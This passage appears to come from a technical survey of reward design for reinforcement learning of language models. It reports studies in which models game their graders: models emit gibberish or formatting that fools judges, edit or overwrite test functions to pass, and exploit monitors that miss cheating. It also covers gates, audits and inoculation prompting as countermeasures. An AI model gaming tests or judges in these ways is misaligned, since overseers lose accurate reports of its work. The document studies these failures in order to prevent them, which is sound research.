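Shi and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. A few pass-or-fail gates check the core facts, and graded checks score everything else. If the headline number in a report is wrong, the whole report fails. If it is right, the model can still earn more for better work on the remaining items. As a formula,

$$R = A \prod_j g_j$$

where each gate *g<sub>j</sub>* is 1 or 0 and *A* is the weighted average of the graded checks.

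Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, the documentation of a tool for building training environments, provides ready-made parts for this. A grader for the contracts could look like this, with a separate class defining each check:

```python
reward = Sequential(
    Gate(OpensAsTable(), threshold=1.0),
    Gate(EachContractOnce(), threshold=1.0),
    WeightedSum([UnitsMatch(), DatesMatch(), NotesJudge()],
                weights=[0.4, 0.4, 0.2]),
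)
```

`Sequential` runs the parts in order and returns 0 as soon as one returns 0. The language-model judge for the notes therefore runs only on tables that contain every contract exactly once.

A gate can still produce groups in which every attempt gets zero. Multiplying by 0.2 instead of 0 would preserve the differences between incomplete tables, but GRPO would enlarge those differences and teach the model to polish tables with missing rows. Starting with shorter tables, which the model can sometimes complete, might work better.

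Other reward designs use similar gates. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed serious violation cancels the credit earned elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. Across three sets of training data, models trained with this method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 visual benchmarks than models trained with ordinary RLVR. The method also differs from ordinary RLVR in several other ways, so the gate's share of that gain is unknown.

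### What happened when only the formula changed

The clearest evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. The usual reward was a weighted sum, in which a reminder to drink water could earn as much as correctly deciding whether someone needs emergency care. The researchers kept the criteria word for word and changed only how they were combined. They measured coverage (the score on detailed criteria like those used in training) and appropriateness (the score on separate criteria written by physicians).

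| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must pass together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. The trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters, and its answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1.

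The researchers could have seen the problem before training. Editing the untrained model's answers to name a checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With grouped criteria, merely naming an item no longer raised the score.

Grouping reduced the damage, but every trained version was still less appropriate than the untrained model. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group and adds a condition that makes the group fail, such as delaying urgent care, and it reached 36.8. Putting all the criteria into one group gave nearly the same appropriateness but lower coverage, and in about two thirds of the groups of attempts, every attempt received the same reward. The results also varied by subject. In science, grouping the original criteria helped little, and in writing, even the weighted sum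 improved appropriateness.

A hard gate can do worse than a sum. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on health, writing and law tasks, using the same criteria and judge. Some criteria depended on others. For example, credit for using evidence required the facts to be right. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score was 66.4 for the sum, 64.0 for hard gates and 72.6 for the paper's soft gates. The three methods ranked in the same order with a Llama model.

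A soft gate reduces the dependent credit according to how doubtful the requirement is. If *p* is the judge's score for the dependent criterion, *q* is the score for its requirement and *λ* is the share of credit that survives when the requirement fails, the adjusted score is

$$p\,\bigl(q + (1-q)\lambda\bigr)$$

Let *p* be 0.9 and *λ* be 0.2, the value for a strong requirement. If the judge's score for the facts rises from 0.45 to 0.55, a hard gate set at 0.5 raises the credit for evidence from 0 to 0.9. The soft gate raises it only from 0.50 to 0.58, so a small error by the judge changes the credit less.

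This may also explain why grouping worked in the medical study, where the judge could read a group of criteria together and give one verdict. With Lv and colleagues' hard gates, by contrast, one mistaken verdict could cancel credit that another had correctly awarded. A check for missing contract identifiers doesn't make such random errors, so it suits a hard gate better than a judge's opinion of faithfulness does.

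Stricter scoring worked better in *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions with several requirements. An all-or-nothing reward led to a final score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for a reward equal to the share of requirements met. But the final test also counted only responses that met every requirement, which favored the all-or-nothing reward. An equal mix of the two rewards reportedly scored 55.7, though its three category scores average 52.8.

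Multiplying rewards helps most when one of them is low for cheating that earns a high score on the other. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also pass by editing the test file. A second network scored how closely each output resembled example solutions, and it easily detected the edited tests. Adding the two rewards still gave cheating credit for passing the tests, while multiplying them brought its total close to zero because the second score was so low. The choice made little difference on a bug-fixing task, where both rewards favored similar solutions.

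A second factor can also fail to improve results. *CriticHack* (2026) multiplied a learned reward for simulated robots by a verifier's estimate of success. On a drawer task, two training runs with the combined score produced 56 and 52 successes in 64 attempts each. Training with the verifier's estimate alone produced 55 and 53.

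## Is a language-model judge harder to fool than a rule?

If a grader lacks a check, such as comparing a revised report with its source, no formula for combining its other checks can make up for that. A language-model judge can make the comparison, but it also makes mistakes, and a model in training can learn to trigger them.

### What a judge adds

A judge that reads the source may catch a revision that changes "some of them may have filed late" to "all of them filed late". Judges miss many such changes, as Kaliutau found, but a rule that doesn't check the source misses all of them. Shi and colleagues note that judges can also assess layout, reasoning and shades of meaning.

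Judges can also accept correct answers in forms that nobody planned for. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a rule treats as different unless someone has written a conversion.

The two kinds of grader tend to err in opposite directions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based mathematics checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The rule did better only because it had the right answer to compare with. Rules that test a stand-in for quality, such as a row count, mostly err by accepting bad work. Both kinds of grader would therefore accept errors in a revised report, but only the judge examines the report's claims.

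### Rules and judges in mathematics

Huang and colleagues compared rule-based and language-model graders on fixed answers and then in training. They collected 8,000 answers to mathematics problems and had GPT-4o label them, after confirming on 1,000 examples that its labels closely matched people's. On a strong reasoning model's answers, three popular rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of the correct ones. The checkers rejected more correct answers when stronger models wrote them.

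For training, the researchers used rules to grade each answer first, then had a small language-model judge review only the answers that the rules had rejected. The trained model's average score on six benchmarks peaked at 57.3, compared with 55.0 for rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

They then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. Among answers the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But it did worse when used in training. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while accuracy, as measured by GPT-4o, did not. The model had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the judge accepted.

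Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on a range of judges. Most judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool. One small mathematics model accepted 77.9% of unsupported assurances that the answer was correct. xVerify, a model trained to give its verdict directly, almost never accepted a worthless answer. A training run with a judge of this kind showed no exploitation.

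These experiments date from 2025 and used judges with at most 7 billion parameters. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) later showed that results depend heavily on the particular grader. Their test used 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard to check automatically.

| Grader | Correct answers it accepts | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based checker | 10.1% | 97.5% |
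| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 100.0% |
| Judge trained to check answers | 49.5% | 89.3% |
| Learned reward model, low pass mark | 91.7% | 67.7% |

The best rule beat the judge on both counts, even on answers chosen because rules struggle with them.

### Which tricks a model finds

Larger judges are not necessarily harder to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought process:" fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

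Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, followed up Huang and colleagues' result with seven judges and 14 kinds of worthless answer. A trick can spread only if the model in training writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates. If the model writes a trick with probability *p*, the judge accepts it with probability *f*, and each training step has *N* outputs, the expected number of rewarded copies per step is

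$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

In their experiments *N* was 256. If a model writes "{" in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. If the model writes another trick in only 0.5% of its answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is about 1.2. The model should exploit "{" first, although the judge accepts the other trick at a higher rate. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first trick to take hold had the highest exposure. It also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs.

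This explains why Huang and colleagues' more accurate judge failed. It accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the model it was made from did so on 13%. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems, models exploited the more accurate judge in three of three runs and the original in one of three.

Models exploited a judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. On a hard problem, an attempt that exploits the judge is often the only one in its group that passes, so GRPO gives it a large advantage.

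Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model's fine-tuning data because the model hardly ever produced them on its own. Three runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation of the most vulnerable judge in 300 steps. The newest judge they tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially one of the 14 tricks, but one can be enough if a model happens to write it.

Blocking a known trick may only lead the model to another. In four further runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one of the tricks, and the model exploited a different one each time. Fine-tuning the judge has a similar limit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training judges on known tricks cut the average number of accepted errors per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. But another search then found new tricks that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

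### Judges with a list of criteria

Mathematics answers are short, and a judge can compare them with a reference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to document grading, where a judge decides whether a long answer meets each criterion in a rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but did not influence training.

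Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check. They calculated the share of these that all three panel members rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, n_k\, j_k}{\sum_k w_k\, n_k}$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k*, *n<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the judge has newly credited it, and *j<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits four criteria of equal weight and the panel rejects one, *E* is 25%.

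| Judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Score against human experts | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 76.3 | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 80.2 | 15% to 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 74.5 | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 80.1 | 19% to 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores rose together, and the share of rejected credits showed no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way on the medical questions. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain.

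The judges made three kinds of mistake, in similar numbers. In the road-safety example, a judge might pass a brief that reports only the fall in injuries or only the fall in traffic when the criterion requires both. It might credit a warning that the brief only implies, or accept a statement about traffic that makes a different claim from the one the criterion names. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both.

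Each combination had only one training run, and the panel may share some of the judges' blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading judges whose errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the untrained model to the medical model trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

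Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% rewarded avoiding faults or getting facts right. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine but did not eliminate it.

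The comparison without a rubric was not neutral either. The panel's instructions were to penalize padding and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This is reasonable, but it favors the untrained model's shorter answers. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the instructions, because the number of incorrect claims also rose during training.

### Answers that only look better

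In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) found a judge whose verdicts depended on formatting. In one of the 16 training runs Su compared, a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4o graded its answers against a reference. The model's score on a separate set of factual questions was about 5% until around step 400, when it began rising to about 95%.

At the end of training, GPT-4o graded answers to a fixed sample of 150 of those questions. It marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference answer. (Su's summary gives 6.7% as the share marked correct, which doesn't match the detailed results.) About 85% of the answers marked correct did not contain the reference answer. The trained model had learned to write headings, bullet points, bold text and made-up sections titled "Key context".

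Su then had GPT-4o add this kind of formatting to other models' answers without changing their content, and their scores rose by 7 to 13 points. When GPT-5 did the reformatting, they rose by 12 to 17. That suggests a general bias towards structured answers, but Su doesn't report whether the reformatted answers contained the reference more often. GPT-5, the stronger model, may have corrected a few.

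A model in training exploits some of a judge's biases sooner than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time by adding 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature. The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. On instruction-following tasks, it took 116 steps to exploit a preference for certain words and 478 to exploit a preference for self-praise. From the start, the words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in poor ones, while self-praise had appeared more often in poor ones. Training on good answers also reinforces the features that are common in them, so a model may exploit a bias towards one of those features first.

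### Inconsistent scores and missing charts

In training, an inconsistent judge adds noise to the reward. If the three identical files that Shi and colleagues' judge scored 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175 formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be about −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02. The effects would cancel out because the text is the same. But if three equally good reports differed in small ways, the same scores would reinforce whatever was different about the one that happened to score highest.

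Averaging several judgments reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't help with a bias like the one Su found. When Su ran that judge five times on the same answers, 95% to 97% of the answers got the same grade every time.

A judge's score also depends on what its software passes to it. The judge that credited charts it had not received gave the memo only 0.5 overall, although the memo was known to be perfect. With the charts included, the same memo scored 0.98. Before calling the judge, a program could count the charts in the file and confirm that each one had been passed on.

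### Dividing the work

Shi and colleagues propose starting from human-written criteria, turning every item that a program can check accurately into a rule, and leaving the rest to a judge. A human expert verifies that the judge receives the right inputs, and each new rule must pass a corruption test before use. The rules and the judge agreed on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed. That is reassuring for those items, but the figure doesn't cover the ones the judge failed.

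The grader that Froger and colleagues built for smartphone assistants already divides the work in this way. It accepted 95% of the successful runs, while a judge given all the actions and criteria at once accepted 83% and passed many more failed runs. Replacing the judge in the combined grader with either of two other models lowered the grader's agreement with people only from 98% to 96%, so how the work is divided seems to matter more than which model is used.

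Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, divides the work differently. A rule decides which of two bands an answer belongs in, and a learned reward model ranks the answers within each band. Let *u* be the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among the answers in the same band. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if the rule accepts the answer} \\ -\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the rule rejects it} \end{cases}$$

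With *α* and *β* both at 0.05, accepted answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05 and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05, so a rejected answer can't get a higher reward than an accepted one, however high the reward model scores it. The method also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter model, tested on problems whose answers are hard to check.

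| Reward | Trained on easily checked problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 57.1 | 54.2 |
| Reward model only | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| HERO | 66.3 | 56.5 |

Most of the benefit came from ranking the rejected answers, some of which were partly or entirely correct. When the rule rejects a whole group, the reward model alone determines what the model learns. GRPO then turns even small differences within the band into large ones. For example, two answers with rewards of −0.05 and 0.05 get advantages of −1 and +1.

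HERO relies on a rule that rarely accepts a wrong answer, and such a rule is realistic in mathematics. If the rule were a word count, revisions with invented claims would score in the upper band along with faithful ones. Only the reward model could then separate them, and a model in training could exploit the reward model's flaws as if there were no rule.

### Are narrow questions harder to exploit?

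Many designers give a judge one narrow question at a time instead of asking for an overall verdict. Su's experience seems to support this. The exploited judge had a long prompt with many examples and special cases. Su replaced it with a five-line prompt for checking only whether the answer means the same as the reference, and has seen no exploitation since. But the old judge was exploited in only one of the original 16 runs. If the new judge were no better and each run had the same 1-in-16 risk, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing no exploitation in 16 runs. It would take 47 runs without exploitation to bring that chance below 5%.

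Froger and colleagues were already asking their judge a narrow question when their agent fooled it with code. In one search task, the agent had to name the person who appeared in most of the user's calendar events, and the judge accepted a convoluted set of if-conditions that contained no name. They stopped this with a style check, which was a second narrow question.

Mahmoud and colleagues' results also count against the claim, because their judges gave a separate verdict on each criterion and the model still exploited them. Some of the criteria were not very narrow, though. About a third of the mistakes involved criteria with several requirements, and splitting these criteria might prevent many of those mistakes. Splitting them would not stop a judge from crediting something an answer only implies, or a statement merely on the right topic. The judges also graded the whole list in a single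 call, but grading each medical criterion by itself changed their agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

The overall verdict showed a decline that the rubric had missed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, too, one overall score based on the same criteria did less damage than adding up separate scores. Narrow questions make a judge's mistakes easier to find and correct, and they are probably better for checking a specific fact, such as whether a source supports a sentence. But a model can satisfy a long list of them while neglecting whatever the list leaves out. Occasionally comparing the overall quality of its answers with the untrained model's, without including the result in the reward, would help to detect this.

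### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on a judge, developers can compare its verdicts with people's. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with about 3,200 expert decisions in each subject. They scored each judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for passes and for failures. The judges on the panel scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which is close to how well human experts agree with one another on similar tasks.

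The weak judge trailed the strong one by only about four points in medicine and six in science, but the two differed greatly in how much they were exploited during training. The experts had marked answers from older GPT-4 models that had not learned to please the judges.

A judge's accuracy can also fall as the answers improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers caught by a judge without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models being judged became stronger. They recommend measuring a judge's errors on the trained model's outputs at the start and end of training. For the document grader, that means having people compare a fresh sample of revisions with their sources after training, including some that the judge scored highly.

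## What can training do when the grader stays imperfect?

Even the repaired graders and the strongest judges described so far accept some bad work, but a developer who has to train with one can still change how the training uses its scores. Moya and colleagues work out in theory when an imperfect grader makes a model worse and what extra information would prevent it.

### How the reward can rise while correct work declines

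Let *p* be the share of outputs that the grader accepts, which is also the average reward, and let *q* be the share of errors among the accepted outputs. The share of all outputs that are correct is then *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose training changes a model that revises reports as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted outputs, *p* | 50% | 80% |
| Errors among the accepted outputs, *q* | 20% | 60% |
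| Correct outputs, *p*(1 − *q*) | 40% | 32% |
| Accepted errors, *pq* | 10% | 48% |

A developer who watches only the reward sees an improvement of 30 points. A rising *q* doesn't always do this much harm. If it had risen only to 40%, correct outputs would have increased to 48%. At any moment *t* in training, the share of correct outputs changes at the rate

$$(1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

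The left-hand term is the correct work gained because more outputs pass, and the right-hand term is the correct work lost because errors make up a larger share of what passes. Correct work declines when the loss exceeds the gain. In the idealised training that Moya and colleagues analyze, the reward never falls, so whenever correct work declines, the reward is rising.

### Two forces behind the growth of errors

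Whether *q* grows depends on how changes to the model's parameters affect three groups of outputs. Let **c**, **e** and **n** be the directions that most quickly make correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs more probable (formally, the gradients of the groups' log-probabilities). The share of errors among accepted outputs grows if

$$\underbrace{(\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{c})\cdot(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{n})}_{\text{leakage}} \;+\; \underbrace{q\,\lVert \mathbf{e}-\mathbf{c}\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}} \;>\; 0$$

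Hack bias, which is never negative, arises because the grader rewards errors along with correct work, so every update partly trains the model to make more errors. This effect is stronger when errors make up a larger share of the work, so their growth can be self-reinforcing.

Leakage is positive when the changes that turn rejected outputs into correct ones help accepted errors even more. Suppose most rejected tables have too few rows. Learning to write 12 rows gets a table accepted, but it may help a model that repeats rows more than it helps one that cleans them. Leakage can be negative if the rejected tables fail because the model skims its input. Learning to read every row then mainly helps correct cleaning, which can outweigh the hack bias.

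Moya and colleagues simulated this with a simple model that chooses from a fixed list of responses. In each of the following cases, the grader at first accepted two thirds of the responses, and 30% of those were errors. The cases differed only in the features of the rejected responses.

| Leakage at the start | Hack bias at the start | Sum | Share of correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
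| −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rose throughout |

A grader's error rate before training was therefore a poor guide to the outcome here, as it was in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

### What the scores cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a program monitoring training can't be guaranteed to steer it away from errors that the grader accepts if the program relies on the training record alone, however long that record is. The record contains every prompt, output, score and parameter update.

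Suppose the grader accepts two revisions of a report, A and B, and one of them contains an invented claim. The grader's scores are the same whichever revision it is, so the training records are identical in both cases, and a training method that relies only on them has to make the same adjustment. If it keeps A and makes B less probable, it removes an error when B contains the invented claim, but removes good work when A does. So no method based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct outputs. By the same reasoning, no such method can guarantee to detect whether the grader has accepted any errors.

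The proof rules out a guarantee, but a method may still succeed on a particular task. The proof also ignores what A and B say. Anyone who compares them with the original report can tell which is faithful, but that judgement uses knowledge that the scores don't contain. Any remedy claimed to reduce accepted errors selectively must obtain such knowledge or assume it.

The theory makes the simplifying assumptions that the grader never changes, that it accepts every correct output, and that training follows the exact average effect of the reward in infinitely small steps. The negative result still holds if the grader also rejects some correct work, because those rejections only add to what the scores leave unknown. The paper's positive result, a way of using audits, may not hold in that case. A model might produce fewer accepted errors but also stop writing the correct outputs that the grader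 wrongly rejects, so total correct work could still fall.

### Correcting the training with audits

An audit checks whether an accepted output is correct. From a sample of audits, a program can estimate the direction **h** in which moving the parameters makes accepted errors more probable, then move them the opposite way. But this may also make correct outputs less probable, because they have much in common with the errors. For example, tables with repeated rows and correctly cleaned tables both have 12 rows.

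Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of **h** that points along **g**, the direction in which acceptance rises fastest. The correction is

$$\mathbf{u} = -\lambda\left(\mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{g}\right)$$

where *λ* sets its strength. For a small enough step, this leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged. Since every accepted output is either correct or an error, whatever probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct outputs. If the auditor checks only a random quarter of the accepted outputs, the program counts each error it finds four times. The estimate is then right on average, but noisier.

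The researchers tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a set of rules. The grader checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Every prompt included a hint with the right last pair and mistakes before it, so a model could pass by copying the hint. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO on 320 responses. The table gives percentages on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

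| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| Grader's reward only | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Correction, all accepted outputs audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Removing the **g** component helped mainly early on. After five rounds, the model was correct 85.0% of the time with the removal and 65.6% without it, but the simpler correction had caught up by the end.

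The task was unusually easy to audit, because a program could check every answer and nearly all the errors came from copying the hint. Reports are harder to audit because they can go wrong in many ways, and an auditor has to read the source to notice. In a run as large as DeepSeek's, with 5.3 million outputs, auditing a quarter of them would take about 1.3 million audits. Moya and colleagues also didn't test the obvious alternative of using the same audits to set the reward of each discovered error to zero. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the method and how much from the labels.

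### Distance penalties, early stopping and ensembles

Most earlier methods limit how far training can move the model, according to *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *K*, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of the starting model. This does limit the damage. If *E* is the probability of an accepted error and *E*<sub>0</sub> is its value in the starting model, then

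$$|E - E_0| \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

With *K* at 0.02, accepted errors can't increase by more than 10 percentage points. But the same inequality holds for any set of outputs, so correct work can't increase by more than 10 points either. Once *K* reaches 2, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. The penalty also relies on the starting model being worth staying close to. If training has already made the model more accurate, pulling it toward the starting model can bring back errors.

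Early stopping requires someone to know when to stop. In Moya and colleagues' simulation, when 30% of the accepted responses were errors at the start, correct work rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, so the turning point could not be detected from the reward. When half of them were errors, correct work fell from the beginning, so it would have been best not to train at all. Regular audits of a small sample could reveal such a decline, even if nobody used the results to correct the training.

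The best-known curves of this kind come from learned reward models. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the small ones and scored the results with the large one. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

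$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, the true score peaks at about 1.36 when *d* is 2.7, and is back to zero when *d* is 7.4. In their experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the true score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

These curves describe learned reward models, and there is little reason to expect a fixed rule to follow them. The errors planted in the arithmetic grader caused anything from a delay to a collapse, depending on the error.

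Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree, for example by using the lowest of their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) found that this reduced the problem, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) showed that some hacking persists because the models share the same errors. An ensemble can expose a mistake only if at least one member doesn't make it, so three programs that only count rows will all accept a table with repeated rows.

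Newer methods constrain the direction of training as well as its distance. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking* steers a model towards flat regions, where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the reward, because the reward should be more accurate there. Moya and colleagues point out that the proof of this assumes, among other things, that the true reward changes smoothly with the output. That is often untrue for text, since changing "some" to "all" can make a true sentence false. In one of their simulations, accepted errors kept growing under this method but fell with the audit correction.

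*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* found that training runs with reward hacking change direction much more than clean runs. Its method restricts updates to a set of directions taken from a clean reference. This depends on knowledge of correctness, because someone has to know that the reference is clean.

### Penalising the shortcuts that a monitor detects

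A developer can also use a monitor, a second program or model that looks for cheating during training. An open experiment from 2025 compared several monitors while training Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems. The prompt named the function that would test the solution, and a flaw in the setup let the model replace that function with its own. Before training, the model tried this in about 0.1% of its answers. When trained with no defence, it found the flaw within about 100 steps and went on to cheat 79% of the time.

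The experiment handled flagged attempts in one of two ways, either subtracting a penalty from the reward or leaving the attempt out of the update. It compared a monitor that had access to the true test results, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity), and a language-model judge. The table shows how often the models cheated after training, with three runs for each combination of monitor and method.

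| Monitor | Penalty | Leaving flagged attempts out |
|---|---|---|
| True test results | About 0% | 0.9% |
| Probe | 0% | One run learned to cheat |
| Language-model judge | No run above 20% | Two runs learned to cheat |

Models trained with the perfect monitor also solved more new problems than a model trained without the flaw. Less accurate monitors made the models worse at programming, and the judge did the most harm. It caught most of the cheating but also flagged many honest solutions. At equal accuracy, leaving out flagged attempts lowered performance by about two percentage points less than penalising them did.

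Leaving flagged attempts out of training failed when the judge flagged too many. In one run, the model's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was often wrong. The judge then flagged almost every attempt, and the model learned mostly from cheating that the judge had missed, which made up nearly all of what remained.

A penalty can fail through simple arithmetic. In a further test, the experiment flipped 10% of the perfect monitor's verdicts, and one of three runs learned to cheat. Passing the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. The penalty was 3 points, so a detected cheat kept 0.5, the same as an honest attempt that failed. But one cheat in ten escaped and earned 3.5, which gave cheating an average of

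$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

Cheating therefore earned a higher average reward than failing honestly. With a penalty equal to the reward, this happens whenever the monitor misses any cheating. Raising the penalty to 4 would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also punish honest solutions more heavily when the monitor flags them by mistake.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

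In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model with a prompt that permits or even requests the shortcut, then removes the prompt after training. For the table of contracts, the developer might write that only the row count matters and that repeating rows is fine. A model that repeats rows is then following its instructions, and the developer hopes it won't repeat rows when someone asks for a clean table.

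In the 2025 experiment, inoculation gave only modest protection, and the results varied greatly between runs. The prompt that worked best against cheating also lowered programming performance the most.

Asking a model to cheat during training seems to reduce later cheating more when the prompt describes the shortcut precisely. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* trained Llama 3.3 70B on programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer. A correct program failed that test, but the model could pass by copying the expected answers from the prompt into its program. When the request to cheat was removed after training, the model still cheated about 50% of the time if the request had been general, and about 0% if it had named this shortcut. One likely reason is that the model already cheated often when told exactly how, so training had less to change.

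A developer who can name the shortcut can usually add a check for it instead of using inoculation. Inoculation may still be useful if the developer doesn't want to train the model against that check, or if the flawed attempts also contain work worth learning from.

The spillway method in the same study works without naming the shortcut in the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers teach the model to want a high score and to stop caring once it has one. When the model is in use, they tell it that its score is already perfect. It then cheated about 10% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others because the model had extra training that included examples of the same shortcut. Correct programs never earned a reward in this setup either, so the study can't show whether a model would learn useful skills during training.

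A developer might also use inoculation to reduce the risk that cheating leads to other kinds of misalignment, even if the cheating itself continues. Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduced this risk in models that learned to cheat.

### Confining the shortcut to removable parameters

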